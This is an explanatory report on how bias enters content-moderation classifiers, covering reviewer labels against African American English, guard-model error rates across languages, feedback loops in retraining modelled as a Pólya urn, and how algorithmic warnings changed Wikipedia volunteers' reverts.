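The link was much weaker for posts in AAE. People who scored higher on racist beliefs were more likely to call these posts racist, but the correlation was only 0.09. Those scores accounted for under 1% of the variation in ratings of the AAE posts (the correlation squared), compared with about 26% for the prejudiced posts. Black and white participants did not differ detectably in how offensive they found AAE. In the second study, where the AAE posts could also contain swearing and slurs, conservatives rated the posts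 as somewhat more offensive.

These results suggest that reviewers' beliefs can leave a group poorly protected from abuse. They explain little about why reviewers so often marked AAE as toxic in the older datasets. Another possible cause is unfamiliarity with the dialect, which does not imply prejudice against its speakers.

### How one round of training can widen a gap

A classifier can enlarge a difference in the labels as well as copy it. Suppose reviewers remove a type of teasing remark 60% of the time in dialect A and 40% of the time in dialect B, although the rules permit it in both. A classifier that accurately predicts reviewers' decisions scores these remarks at 0.60 and 0.40. If the platform removes everything above 0.5, it removes all of the remarks in dialect A and none of those in dialect B. The gap in false positive rates for these remarks grows from 20 percentage points to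 100.

This happens because reviewers' decisions vary from one remark to the next, whereas a threshold treats all posts with the same score alike. The result depends on several conditions:

- **The classifier can tell the dialects apart.** If it can't, and the two are equally common, it scores every remark at 0.50 and treats both groups the same.
- **The threshold falls between the two scores.** At 0.3 the platform removes every remark, and at 0.7 it removes none, so the gap disappears in both cases.
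- **Nothing else in the text predicts the reviewers' decisions.** Suppose half the remarks in each dialect contain a swear word. Reviewers remove 80% of these in dialect A and 60% in dialect B, but only 40% and 20% of the rest. The averages are still 60% and 40%, but a threshold of 0.5 now removes exactly the half with swear words in both dialects.
- **The platform acts on the threshold automatically.** If it sends posts above 0.5 to reviewers instead, they remove 60% of the remarks in dialect A. None of the remarks in dialect B reach them, so the gap is 60 points, which is still three times the original.

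A high threshold doesn't rule out the problem. If a platform removes posts that score above 0.95, the same all-or-nothing result can occur when reviewers condemn 96% of one kind of post and 94% of another. But such a threshold affects only posts that reviewers condemn almost unanimously, which should include fewer harmless ones.

Xia and colleagues argue that real classifiers amplify bias in this first round. When a classifier labels an AAE tweet toxic although reviewers had passed it, it is harsher than they were. A high false positive rate alone doesn't prove amplification, because the classifier may also pass other tweets by the same group that reviewers labelled toxic. However, in Sap and colleagues' 2019 results, the errors in both directions favoured White-aligned English, which supports the argument.

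### Guard models and language-model moderators in 2026

The classifiers in these studies are now old. Many newer systems are large language models, including guard models, which developers have adapted to judge whether text is harmful. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) reports that Perspective API is being phased out.

Harmless mentions of a group now seem to trigger fewer false positives. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four language models in September 2026 with HateCheck, a public set of short hateful and harmless statements. All four scored above 95% on balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on hateful and harmless cases. When Wang and Song compared results on 421 sentence templates, changing only which of seven groups was named, most of the apparent differences in false positives disappeared. They traced those differences to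 reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups.

A different bias remained in two models, which missed hateful statements about women more often than identical statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. Researchers found a similar weakness in older classifiers in 2021. For 22 of the 30 templates in which one model missed a statement about women, its written explanations described that statement as personal dislike or an attack on an individual, but cited protected status when the same sentence named another group. A model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its decision, but the pattern gives engineers something specific to investigate.

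Reclaimed slurs are still difficult to classify. Chance and Chang tested four moderation systems and four general-purpose language models on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. No system reliably agreed with the judgments of people from the communities concerned, and all did worst on language reclaimed by Black communities. The models tested, which included GPT-4o and LlamaGuard 3, are well behind the best available in late 2026, so the newest systems may do better.

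The differences between languages are larger. In October 2026, *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston) tested a list of offensive words, an older kind of toxicity classifier and three guard models, all openly available, in eleven languages. The hateful test cases contained no slurs, swearing or explicit insults. The harmless ones resembled hate on the surface, for example by quoting a hateful remark to condemn it. The table shows results for the two larger guard models in five of the languages.

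| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless posts flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless posts flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| Spanish | 30.5% | 9.3% | 63.5% | 4.3% |
| Polish | 31.1% | 18.6% | 63.9% | 2.9% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

Both models produced the fewest false positives in Hindi but also missed the most hate there, so judging them by false positives alone would overlook that Hindi speakers are the least protected. PolyGuard flagged more harmless posts in Arabic than in any other language, and it missed more hate in Arabic than in any language except Hindi.

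The researchers also measured how often each system scored a hateful case higher than a harmless one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. In Arabic, the rate was 55% for a small version of Qwen3Guard and 59% for the larger one. In Hindi, it was 54% for both. The average across the other nine languages rose from 65% to 81%, so the gap between languages was wider for the more capable model. Of the 55 combinations of system and language, 51 did reliably worse than individual native speakers.

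All three researchers run or advise Tuteliq, a company that develops moderation systems, and they declare an interest in the approach the paper recommends. They published their code and results, which makes the figures easier to check. The more important limits are that the test cases are artificial and that developers designed the guard models to screen chatbot requests, not social media posts.

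Real posts are also difficult to classify. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), which studied tweets in several languages and included GPT-5.1 among its models, found that an average of 38% of the tweets with the highest 0.5% of hate scores were offensive but not hateful. Dialect bias can mean either too much enforcement or too little. *Not Safe for All* (2026) found that, in image generators, one text filter blocked too many harmless requests in non-standard English dialects, while OpenAI's moderation tool missed too many toxic ones.

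None of these tests traces a model's errors to particular reviewers. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text as well as from labelled examples, and Sabadin and colleagues note that guard models' non-English training data is mostly machine-translated from English. A model could do poorly in Arabic because it had too few good examples, even if the people who labelled them weren't prejudiced.

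### Choosing reviewers and what to show them

One response to biased labels is to hire experts to do the labelling. Davidson and colleagues tested one classifier trained on tweets labelled by feminist and anti-racism activists, and it still marked tweets by the Black-aligned group as sexist almost twice as often as those by the white-aligned group (2.3% against 1.2%). The researchers who built that dataset found the tweets by searching for particular terms, so the selection may have contributed to the gap as much as the labels did.

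Another approach is to choose reviewers who resemble the platform's users. *Whose Judgments Count?* (Chen and Lee, 2026) used decisions by 16,221 Americans about whether 102,463 online comments should stay up. Women were more likely than men to want the same comment removed, as were Black and Asian people compared with white people, and lesbian, gay or bisexual (LGB) people compared with non-LGB people. The study then simulated pools of 20 reviewers and calculated how much of the toxicity each group perceived would be removed.

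As the share of men in the reviewer pool rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction for women fell from 22.5% to 12%. A pool that matched the US population narrowed most gaps but still left Black and LGB people with the least protection. When one randomly chosen reviewer decided on each comment, LGB people received equal protection only once they made up about 40% of the pool.

The participants expressed their own preferences rather than applying a platform's policy, and the dataset deliberately included many contentious comments. The simulation also doesn't measure whose posts the reviewers would remove. A pool of reviewers that better protects a group from abuse could still misread that group's dialect.

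Reviewers' decisions also depend on what they know about the author. In a 2019 experiment by Sap and colleagues, separate groups of reviewers judged 1,351 tweets. Without extra information, reviewers said that 42.5% of the tweets in African American English could offend someone. This fell to 33.1% when the instructions identified the dialect and to 30.1% when they asked reviewers to consider the author's likely race. The experiment does not show that every changed label was more accurate. Some participants may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, and dialect is an unreliable guide to a person's race.

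Giving reviewers context has limited value if the classifier receives only the text. Suppose reviewers can see whether two people are friends, and correctly mark a slur as abusive in the 30% of cases where it is used between strangers. A classifier without that information scores every use at 0.30, so any threshold will either remove both the friendly greetings and the attacks or leave both up. The platform needs to give the classifier the same context or send such posts to people who can see it.

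### Majority vote and minority judgments

Platforms and researchers often ask several reviewers to label a post and keep only the majority's answer. This reduces the effect of careless mistakes, but it can also erase a minority's judgment. Suppose 20% of reviewers recognize a coded insult because it targets their group, and 90% of them would remove it, compared with 10% of the other reviewers. A randomly chosen reviewer would then remove the insult 26% of the time, but a majority of five would do so only 11% of the time. The targeted group would have to make up half of all reviewers before a majority was as likely to remove the insult as to leave it up.

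Chen and Lee's simulations show a similar effect. When a majority of five reviewers decided each comment, LGB people remained less protected than others until they made up about 70% of the reviewer pool, and Black people remained less protected than white people until they made up about 60%. These figures are less certain than those for single reviewers, because most participants hadn't rated the same comments and the researchers had to estimate the missing votes.

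Majority voting can also widen the gap in the earlier example before training begins. If each reviewer independently removes 60% of the remarks in dialect A and 40% of those in dialect B, a majority vote among five reviewers removes 68% of A and 32% of B, which widens the gap from 20 points to 36.

If the platform keeps every reviewer's label, engineers can train the classifier to predict the share of reviewers who would remove a post. In the coded-insult example, the score would be 0.26, but it would also be 0.26 if 26% of every group objected. To see that the targeted group almost unanimously wants the insult removed, engineers also need to know which reviewer gave each label, and ideally something about the reviewers' backgrounds. Collecting that information reduces reviewers' privacy, but without it the platform can't tell a split between groups from ordinary disagreement.

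### Written policy, personal offence and legitimate disagreement

The question reviewers are asked also affects the labels. In the 2019 experiment, reviewers without extra information said that 26.9% of AAE tweets offended them personally and that 42.5% could offend someone. A classifier trained on answers to the second question would remove far more tweets, even with the same reviewers and tweets.

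A written policy is a better basis for labels than personal offence because someone else can check a decision against it, but it doesn't guarantee equal treatment. The reviewers who labelled the two Twitter datasets in that study had detailed definitions, and their labels were still strongly linked to dialect. Definitions don't guarantee equal treatment by language models either. Wang and Song gave their models a definition of hate speech that listed sex as a protected characteristic, but the gap for women remained. The definition didn't mention immigrants, and with it, one model missed more hate against them. Chance and Chang found that adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use changed the models' explanations more than their decisions.

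Some disagreements have no correct answer that a policy could reveal. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked 21 people to label posts containing a slur that their own community had reclaimed. Agreement was very low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for an anti-gay slur and 0.21 for "bitch". The researchers recruited only through networks for people in AI and gave them no training, so agreement might be higher elsewhere. But their interviews suggested that the differences came partly from people's experiences with these words, not from carelessness. This also complicates Chance and Chang's later finding, based on the same posts, that models agreed poorly with community judgments about the n-word. Part of the reason may be that community members didn't agree with each other.

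Binns and colleagues argue that no classifier can be neutral when people legitimately hold different norms. One forum may want to ban language that another allows, without either being wrong. On this view, disagreement among reviewers is information about what different communities want, and an engineer who treats one side's labels as errors imposes the other side's norm.

The argument doesn't apply to every disagreement with the majority. A platform that bans racist abuse has no reason to train its classifier on the views of someone who doesn't object to it. The platform can reasonably correct labels that contradict a clear policy, but when the policy is unclear, it has to decide whose interpretation to enforce. That choice also affects how it measures the classifier's success. In Sabadin and colleagues' test, native speakers marked 55% of the supposedly harmless French cases as hateful,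 so a classifier that agreed with them would have scored poorly.

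## Retraining: how the classifier's choices skew its next training set

A classifier trained once on biased labels has a fixed bias. If the platform retrains it on posts that the previous version helped select, the bias can change from one version to the next, even if reviewers and the users who report posts behave as before.

### Labels that exist only for reviewed posts

Selective labels are a problem in many fields besides moderation. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) uses the example of bail. A court learns whether a defendant would return for a hearing only if the judge releases them. The records therefore contain no direct evidence about defendants kept in jail, who may be quite different from those released.

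A platform can obtain the labels it lacks by paying reviewers to check any post. A court has no equivalent option, because nobody can find out what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

Statisticians often correct an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to underrepresented cases. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that standard corrections often fail with selective labels, even if the data include every factor that influenced which cases were labeled. For example, if reviewers never looked at a certain kind of post, the sample has no labeled posts of that kind to give more weight to.

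Selective labels also make the damage hard to notice. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) points out that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decisions of the system it is supposed to improve. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) describes the same problem with recommendations, where feedback on recommended items makes the training data less representative and also skews the test if engineers add it to the test data. A classifier that overlooks one community's violations can score well on a test set that omits those violations.

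### An urn as a model of retraining

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this problem mathematically for software that decides where to send police patrols. The software learns from crimes that residents report and crimes that officers discover. Residents can report a crime anywhere, but officers discover crimes only where the software has sent them.

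The model is a Pólya urn, an imaginary container of coloured balls. Each ball stands for a recorded crime, and its colour shows the region. Every day someone draws a ball at random, sends the patrol to that region and puts the ball back. If the patrol discovers a crime, the urn gains another ball of the same colour. A region with many balls therefore gets more patrols, which give it more chances to gain balls.

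The model translates to moderation as follows.

| Urn | Policing | Moderation |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing a colour | Patrolling a region | Reviewing a post from a community |
| Ball added only for the colour drawn | Discovered crime | Violation found by proactive detection and confirmed by a reviewer |
| Ball added whichever colour comes up | Reported crime | User report |
| Share of balls | Region's share of patrols | Community's share of review effort |

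Suppose communities A and B publish the same number of posts, and 10% of each community's posts break the rules. Reviewers judge A's posts correctly and confirm 10% of those they see as violations. They also catch all of B's violations, but they misread B's dialect and wrongly mark another 2% of the posts they see as violations, so they confirm 12%. Because the communities break the rules equally often, a fair platform would split its review effort equally between them.

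Users are less fair than the reviewers. In each round of the model, reports arrive at a rate of 0.10 for A and 0.163 for B. The 1.63 ratio comes from the largest odds ratio in Enock and colleagues' experiments. If the platform divided its review effort by reports alone, B would get 62.0% of it (0.163 ÷ 0.263).

### Fair reviewers do not erase an unfair start

Suppose reviewers are fair and confirm violations in 10% of the posts they see from either community. The platform no longer uses reports, but its records from when it did contain 38 violations from A and 62 from B. Even fair decisions may not bring B's share back to 50% over time.

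The new records keep the skew even though every individual decision is correct. Reviewers now see 62 posts from B for every 38 from A. They confirm a tenth of each, so 62% of the new records also come from B, and B still looks like the bigger problem.

The share fluctuates by chance at first, then settles. Using an existing theorem about urns, Ensign and colleagues show that the final share is random, drawn from a beta distribution set by the two starting counts. With starting counts of 62 and 38 records, the average final share is 62%, and about 95% of draws fall between 52% and 71%. With one record from each community, every share from 0% to 100% would be equally likely. The rate at which people break the rules affects only how quickly records accumulate, not where the share settles.

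### A small difference takes everything

When the reviewers' bias is restored, B's share of the new records is higher than its share of the review effort. If B receives half the review effort, its share of the new records is 0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.10), or 54.5%. If it receives 62%, its share is 66.2%. Whatever the current split, the odds (B's share divided by A's) are 1.2 times as high in the new records as in the old ones, so B's share keeps rising toward 100%.

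Ensign and colleagues prove that this happens with probability 1 whenever the two rates differ. With a crime rate of 10% in one region and 11% in the other, all patrols eventually go to the second region. The difference is real in their example and an artifact of the reviewers' decisions in this one, but the urn model's outcome is the same because it depends only on the ball counts.

The proof concerns the very long run, and how soon a platform would reach that point depends on how much old data it keeps. If it keeps every record, the old ones dilute the new. Ignoring chance, B's share then rises from 62% to 80% only after the total number of records has grown about 170-fold.

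If the platform instead retrains only on data from the latest period, the odds grow by a factor of 1.2 each time, and five retrainings are enough. This is a problem because platforms need recent data to keep up with new slang. Ensign and colleagues also added forgetting to their simulations by giving each ball a 1% chance of disappearing after every round, and the patrols still ended up in one region.

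### How user reports hold the loop back

Most platforms learn from both proactive detections and reports. Ensign and colleagues give discovered crimes a weight w_d and reported crimes a weight w_r, where the two add up to 1. Write b for B's share of review effort. In an average round, the communities gain:

- B: w_d × 0.12 × b + w_r × 0.163
- A: w_d × 0.10 × (1 − b) + w_r × 0.10

Only the detections depend on b, because reports arrive wherever the reviewers happen to be looking. The split stops moving when B's share of the new records equals its share of the effort:

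b = B's gain ÷ (A's gain + B's gain)

With both weights at 0.5, this simplifies to 0.02b² + 0.243b − 0.163 = 0. The solution between 0 and 1 is b = 0.637, so B ends up with 63.7% of the review effort.

Ensign and colleagues solve the equation in general, for A's share. Let d_A and d_B be the rates at which reviewers confirm violations, and r_A and r_B the rates of reports. Then:

A's share = ν − √(ν² − w_r r_A ÷ Δ)

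where Δ = w_d(d_B − d_A) and ν = ½ + w_r(r_A + r_B) ÷ 2Δ

For a detection weight of 0.9, Δ is 0.018 and ν is 1.2306. A's share is 1.2306 − √(1.5143 − 0.5556) = 25.1%, and B's is 74.9%.

The next table repeats the calculation for other weights. Its last two columns each remove one bias, to separate the reporters' contribution from the reviewers'.

| Weight on detections | New records that come from detections | B's share, both biases | B's share if reports are equal | B's share if reviewers are fair |
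|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 62.0% | 50.0% | 62.0% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 63.7% | 52.5% | 62.0% |
| 0.9 | 80% | 74.9% | 69.2% | 62.0% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | Depends on starting records |

Reports limit the shift towards B because 62.0% of them concern B, however much attention B already gets. Detections always favour B slightly more than the current effort does, so giving them more weight weakens that limit. At a weight of 0.9, the split settles where 78.1% of detections and 62.0% of reports concern B. Detections supply about 80% of the new records, so 74.9% of all new records concern B.

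With fair reviewers, B's share stays at 62.0% at any mixture, because detections copy the split in the reports. The loop then reproduces the reporters' bias, and amplifies it only if confirmation rates differ.

With both biases present, B gets 74.9% of reviews, compared with 62.0% if reports alone determined the split and 54.5% if reviews were allocated in proportion to reviewers' confirmation rates. This skew harms both communities. If 10,000 reviews were split evenly, reviewers would wrongly condemn 100 of B's posts and find 500 violations in A. When B gets 74.9%, they wrongly condemn 150 of B's posts and find only 251 violations in A, so people in A face more abuse.

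Companies change this balance. Facebook (2020) announced a shift towards proactive detection, and in January 2025 Meta partly reversed it. Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as saying that for less severe violations the company would "rely on someone reporting an issue before we take action". In the urn model, the shift towards proactive detection strengthens the loop and the partial return to user reports weakens it, but the return also gives more influence to whoever reports most.

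### Counting violations or measuring rates

The urn records only violations, whereas Facebook's reviewers can also record a post as benign (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, *QUEST*, 2021). A platform that knows how many posts its reviewers cleared can therefore calculate the rate of violations among reviewed posts.

Suppose communities A and B each publish 10,000 posts, and reviewers look at a random 3,800 of A's and 6,200 of B's. They confirm 380 violations in A and 744 in B. B's count is almost twice A's, but the rates among reviewed posts are 10% for A and 12% for B, and they would be the same if the platform reversed the split. If the platform divides review effort in proportion to these rates, B gets 54.5% of it after every retraining, so the reviewers' bias remains but doesn't grow.

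A builder can accidentally turn the rate back into a count by including unreviewed posts in the training set as examples of permitted speech. The classifier then learns that 744 of B's 10,000 posts are violations (7.4%) and 380 of A's (3.8%), but those rates depend on which posts reviewers checked. The table follows both methods, assuming the platform uses only the latest data and divides its effort in proportion to the estimated rates.

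| Retrainings | B's share, unreviewed posts stored as permitted | B's share, reviewed posts only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.0% | 62.0% |
| 1 | 66.2% | 54.5% |
| 2 | 70.1% | 54.5% |
| 5 | 80.2% | 54.5% |
| 10 | 91.0% | 54.5% |

Storing automatic removals as confirmed violations has a similar effect. If the classifier removes 100 jokes and reviewers would have upheld only 90 of those removals, the training set still records 100 violations. The next version then becomes more confident that such jokes break the rules, even though no one has reviewed them.

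Using rates doesn't solve everything, because a platform can estimate them only for posts it keeps reviewing. Suppose 10% of A's posts are violations. If reviewers check 20 of them, there is a 12% chance that they find no violations. If the platform then concludes that A needs no review, it will never discover its mistake. If it had overestimated A's rate instead, it would have sent more of A's posts to reviewers and soon corrected the estimate. A classifier fitted to rates therefore tends to get stuck on underestimates, which leave violations up.

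The classifier's skewed predictions may eventually improve. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) simulated a recommender system that learned about users' interest in an item only when it recommended the item. Its predictions quickly became accurate for the group with more interest but stayed poor for the other group much longer. Predictions for the second group eventually improved because random variation in the data led the system to recommend the item to a few of its members. In moderation, a user report or a review triggered by high view counts could similarly happen to provide data the classifier would otherwise lack.

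### Features, rankings and full queues

A real classifier scores posts by their features instead of keeping a tally for each community. If both communities use a phrase equally often, the classifier may merge their confirmation rates of 10% and 12% into 11%, so A inherits some of the mistakes that reviewers made about B. The urn better describes speech that only one community uses, such as a dialect or a reclaimed slur.

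The urn also divides effort in proportion to the records, whereas reviewers usually take the highest-ranked posts first. Like a removal threshold, a ranking can turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in treatment without any retraining. If every post from B scored 0.12, every post from A scored 0.10 and reviewers had time for only half the posts, they would review only posts from B.

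Limited staff make this worse. In one of Makhijani and colleagues' simulations, moving a queue to a different review centre raised the centre's workload from 96.4% to 99.6% of its capacity and the average time to a decision from 189 to 1,343 seconds. When a centre is that close to its limit, even a few extra posts from B can delay many of A's.

Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, show how a category can drop out of the training data. They simulated a system that gave the benefit of the doubt to posts it had little data on, which should have encouraged it to review them. One type of post was harmful half the time and circulated for a long time. Another was harmful 95% of the time but circulated for only a tenth as long. The first type always had the longer queue, so reviewers saw none of the roughly 38,000 posts of the second type that arrived during the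 simulation, and the system never learned that they were harmful.

When the two types of post circulated for more similar periods, the system did start to review both. Lykouris and Weng also assume that reviewers make no mistakes and that the nature of each type of post never changes. Their result shows that a loop can hide violations through neglect rather than prejudice, even when every label is correct.

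Their paper also summarizes a method that Meta's researchers published in 2022 and said the company had deployed at scale. The method adds a bonus for uncertainty to its estimate of a post's severity, and it trains on posts that reviewers clear as well as those they remove. Both features should weaken the urn model's feedback loop. But the method is designed to send reviewers the most severe violations, so they are unlikely to see posts that it confidently scores as harmless.

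### Appeals, departures and changing speech

Appeals can weaken the loop if the platform corrects the labels in its training data. In the example, reviewers wrongly confirm 2 of every 100 posts they see from B as violations. If appeals reversed both decisions, the confirmation rates would be equal, and B's share would return to the 62.0% set by the reports. If appeals reversed one of the two, B's share at a detection weight of 0.9 would fall from 74.9% to 69.3%. With detections alone, it would still reach 100%, because B's confirmation rate would be 11% and the other rate 10%.

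Reviewers' judgments may also shift. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports a field experiment with people who labelled medical images, some of which had known answers and came with feedback. The choice of feedback images changed how people labelled the other images, even though the true share of positive cases among the others stayed the same. Combining several people's labels was not enough to remove the bias. If moderators react similarly, a queue that the classifier has filled with B's violations could change the confirmation rates, which are fixed in the urn model.

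Some of B's members may also leave after too many of their permitted posts are removed. In another of Pagan and colleagues' simulations, users left a platform when it recommended nothing to them, and newcomers tended to resemble those who remained. One group shrank from 504 of 1,000 users to 89. On a moderated platform, B's share of the recorded violations would fall as its members left. Someone watching only that share might think the feedback loop was weakening, even though the classifier had fewer and fewer examples of B's ordinary speech to learn from.

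Some users stay on the platform and rephrase their posts. Those who want to post abuse may move to places or spellings that reviewers rarely check, which raises the true violation rate there. If users report the new abuse, reviewers return to the neglected area and the feedback loop weakens. If nobody reports it, the classifier misses more abuse. *Selective Control under Noisy Perception* (2026) simulated users who adapted to error-prone enforcement. Harmless posts became more common and productive posts less common. The share of dangerous posts rose from 20% to about 22% because some users moved towards dangerous content faster than enforcement removed it.

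### Moderation without retraining

Some newer systems don't need retraining when a policy changes. *CoPE* (2025) describes a small language model that labels posts according to any written policy an engineer gives it. If the platform never trains such a model on its own enforcement decisions, this loop can't start, though the model keeps any bias it began with. The paper recommends that future versions incorporate moderators' feedback, appeals and past decisions, which would be useful but could reintroduce the loop.

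*Case as Judge* (2026) avoids training by comparing each new post with a library of earlier cases and deciding the outcome by a vote among those that are sufficiently similar. Twenty senior moderators labelled the first cases and accepted a batch only when their agreement exceeded 95%. The library then grows from the system's own moderation logs, after people audit a sample. If the logs or audits cover one community more thoroughly than others, the library will too, and later decisions will reflect that even if the underlying model doesn't change.

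### No measurement from a live platform

No published study appears to have measured this loop over successive retrainings on a real platform. The closest work is theoretical or based on simulations. *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (2026) treats moderation as a cycle in which each intervention changes the platform the moderator observes next, but tests the idea only in simulation. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) analyses how a system should learn when experts have limited time and give feedback only on the cases they review.

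Measuring the loop directly would require the scores from several consecutive versions of a classifier, a record of why each post went to review, and labels for a random sample of posts from each period. Platforms could collect all of this, but outside researchers can't. Without the random samples, a rise in B's share of the review queue could come from the loop or from B's members breaking the rules more often.

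## When the classifier influences reviewers or replaces them

In the urn model, the classifier affects which posts reviewers see but not how they judge them. On real platforms, reviewers may see the classifier's score, or a warning based on it, and judge the post differently as a result. A platform can also skip the reviewer and store the classifier's output as the label. Either way, the classifier's mistakes can enter the training data even if the platform picks posts for review at random.

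### What a warning does to nearly identical edits

Volunteers on Wikipedia check one another's edits and revert (undo) those they consider damaging. TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2021), in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, studied a tool that warned volunteers about suspicious edits on 23 language editions between January 2019 and March 2020. A model called ORES estimated the probability that an edit was damaging, and the tool put a coloured mark beside edits that scored above certain thresholds. The researchers call these marks flags, but they come from the model's scores, not from user reports.

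Edits with a warning are worse on average than edits without one, so the researchers isolated the warning's effect by looking only at edits that scored within 0.03 of a threshold. An edit just above the threshold is about as likely to be damaging as one just below it, but only the first carries a warning. A sudden jump in reverts at the threshold should therefore come from the warning. The researchers counted an edit as reverted if someone other than its author undid it within 48 hours.

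The table gives their estimates for the English edition, which they describe as representative.

| Warning | Editors | Reverted just below the threshold | Reverted just above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maybe damaging | All | about 5.6% | about 17% |
| Maybe damaging | Unregistered | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| Maybe damaging | Registered | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| Maybe damaging | Registered, no user page | 5.6% | 18.1% |
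| Maybe damaging | Registered, with user page | 4.0% | 7.4% |
| Likely damaging | All | about 25% | about 47% |
| Likely damaging | Unregistered | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| Likely damaging | Registered | 15.5% | 44.5% |
| Very likely damaging | All | about 73% | about 80% |

The mildest warning tripled the chance of a revert and led volunteers to treat unregistered and registered editors more equally. Wikipedia identifies unregistered editors by IP address instead of username, and volunteers have long been suspicious of them. Without a warning, volunteers reverted unregistered editors' edits almost three times as often as registered editors' edits with similar scores. With a "maybe damaging" warning, they reverted them 1.3 times as often, and the gap fell from 8.9 percentage points to 4.9. At the "likely damaging" threshold, the gap fell from 18.0 points to 5.7.

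The same tool had the opposite effect on registered editors without a user page (Wikipedia's version of a profile, which newcomers often lack). The gap between them and editors with a user page grew from 1.6 points to 10.7. The "very likely damaging" warning also had a larger effect on unregistered editors than on registered ones. That result is less reliable, because far fewer edits score high enough to trigger the warning, and on some editions bots revert edits that do.

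### How a biased model can make decisions more equal

ORES was itself biased against unregistered editors, because it overestimated the chance that their edits were damaging. Yet its warnings narrowed the gap between them and registered editors. Supporters of algorithms in criminal justice similarly argue that even a biased model may discriminate less than judges do on their own.

For example, suppose unregistered and registered editors each make 100 damaging edits. Volunteers watch unregistered editors closely and catch 80 of their damaging edits, but only 30 of those by registered editors. A biased model then flags 90% of the damaging edits by unregistered editors and 60% of those by registered editors. Suppose volunteers catch every flagged edit, and within each group the model is equally likely to flag edits they would have caught anyway and edits they would have missed. They now catch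 98 and 72, so the gap shrinks from 50 edits to 26. This happens because volunteers were already catching most of the damage by unregistered editors, so the model helps them catch only 18 more of those edits, compared with 42 more by registered editors.

The same model would create a gap if volunteers had treated both groups equally. If they caught 50 damaging edits from each group on their own, they would catch 95 from one group and 80 from the other with the warnings. TeBlunthuis and colleagues suggest that something like this explains the result for user pages. Volunteers had treated editors with and without user pages almost alike, so the warnings had little existing bias to offset. To predict the effect of a biased classifier, a platform therefore needs to know how its reviewers behave without it.

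In a blog post also called *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, TeBlunthuis notes that Wang and Zhu (2022) replicated much of this work in a follow-up study, *How are ML-Based Online Content Moderation Systems Actually Used?* Their results also indicated that the effect may depend on differences between Wikipedia communities.

Equal revert rates don't prove that the decisions were right. To look for mistakes, TeBlunthuis and colleagues measured how often a third person undid a revert. For unregistered editors, the share of reverts undone fell from 3.08% to 2.81% at the "likely damaging" threshold and from 3.33% to 2.92% at "very likely damaging". They found no detectable change for editors without user pages. The small drops suggest fewer mistaken reverts, but the third person may have seen the same warning and left a mistaken revert alone because of it.

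The researchers also couldn't tell whether Wikipedia as a whole became fairer after it introduced the tool, because revert rates varied too much over time. Critics of algorithmic decisions object that a complex model can hide discrimination from the people affected. This is less of a problem on Wikipedia, where anyone can look up an edit's score, than on commercial platforms that keep their scores secret.

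### Labels that depend on the model

Suppose engineers used Wikipedia's reverts as labels for a new model. Among edits by registered editors, 46 of every 1,000 just below the old system's "maybe damaging" threshold would be labelled damaging, compared with 143 of every 1,000 nearly identical edits just above it. The new model would learn that edits above the threshold are three times as likely to be damaging, although the threshold was an arbitrary setting.

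The extra 97 labels aren't necessarily wrong. Volunteers may have noticed real damage they would otherwise have missed. If so, the labels above the line are better than those below it. But the engineers can no longer treat the reverts as independent evidence that the old model was right, because the old model helped cause them.

ORES avoided much of this problem. Volunteers labelled edits for its training set separately, in an interface that hid whether the author was registered. However, its developers also included edits by established editors, assuming they weren't damaging. This resembles storing unreported posts as permitted, and it may have contributed to the bias against unregistered editors.

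People also follow a model's suggestions when they label data specifically for training and testing. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 people to label excerpts from community discussions by theme, such as vaccine hesitancy or housing costs. Some worked alone, while others saw suggestions from GPT-4 or Llama 3.1. Those who saw suggestions often adopted them, which significantly changed the distribution of labels. They also felt more confident but worked no faster.

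The language models appeared to perform significantly better when the researchers tested them against labels that people had made with model suggestions. Suppose a classifier agrees with reviewers working alone on 70 of 100 posts. If reviewers who see the classifier's answer adopt it in half of the other 30 cases, agreement rises to 85, although the classifier has not changed. An engineer who tested the classifier against these labels could mistake the reviewers' deference for an improvement in the classifier.

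The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. It notes that the strength of this bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for their decisions.

Professional moderators may be less susceptible to automation bias than the people in many experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine studies and none in four. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own field. Other studies of such experts did find automation bias, but the evidence was much weaker than in studies of online workers with no stake in the outcome. But Wikipedia's volunteers were doing real work they had chosen, and a warning still changed their decisions considerably.

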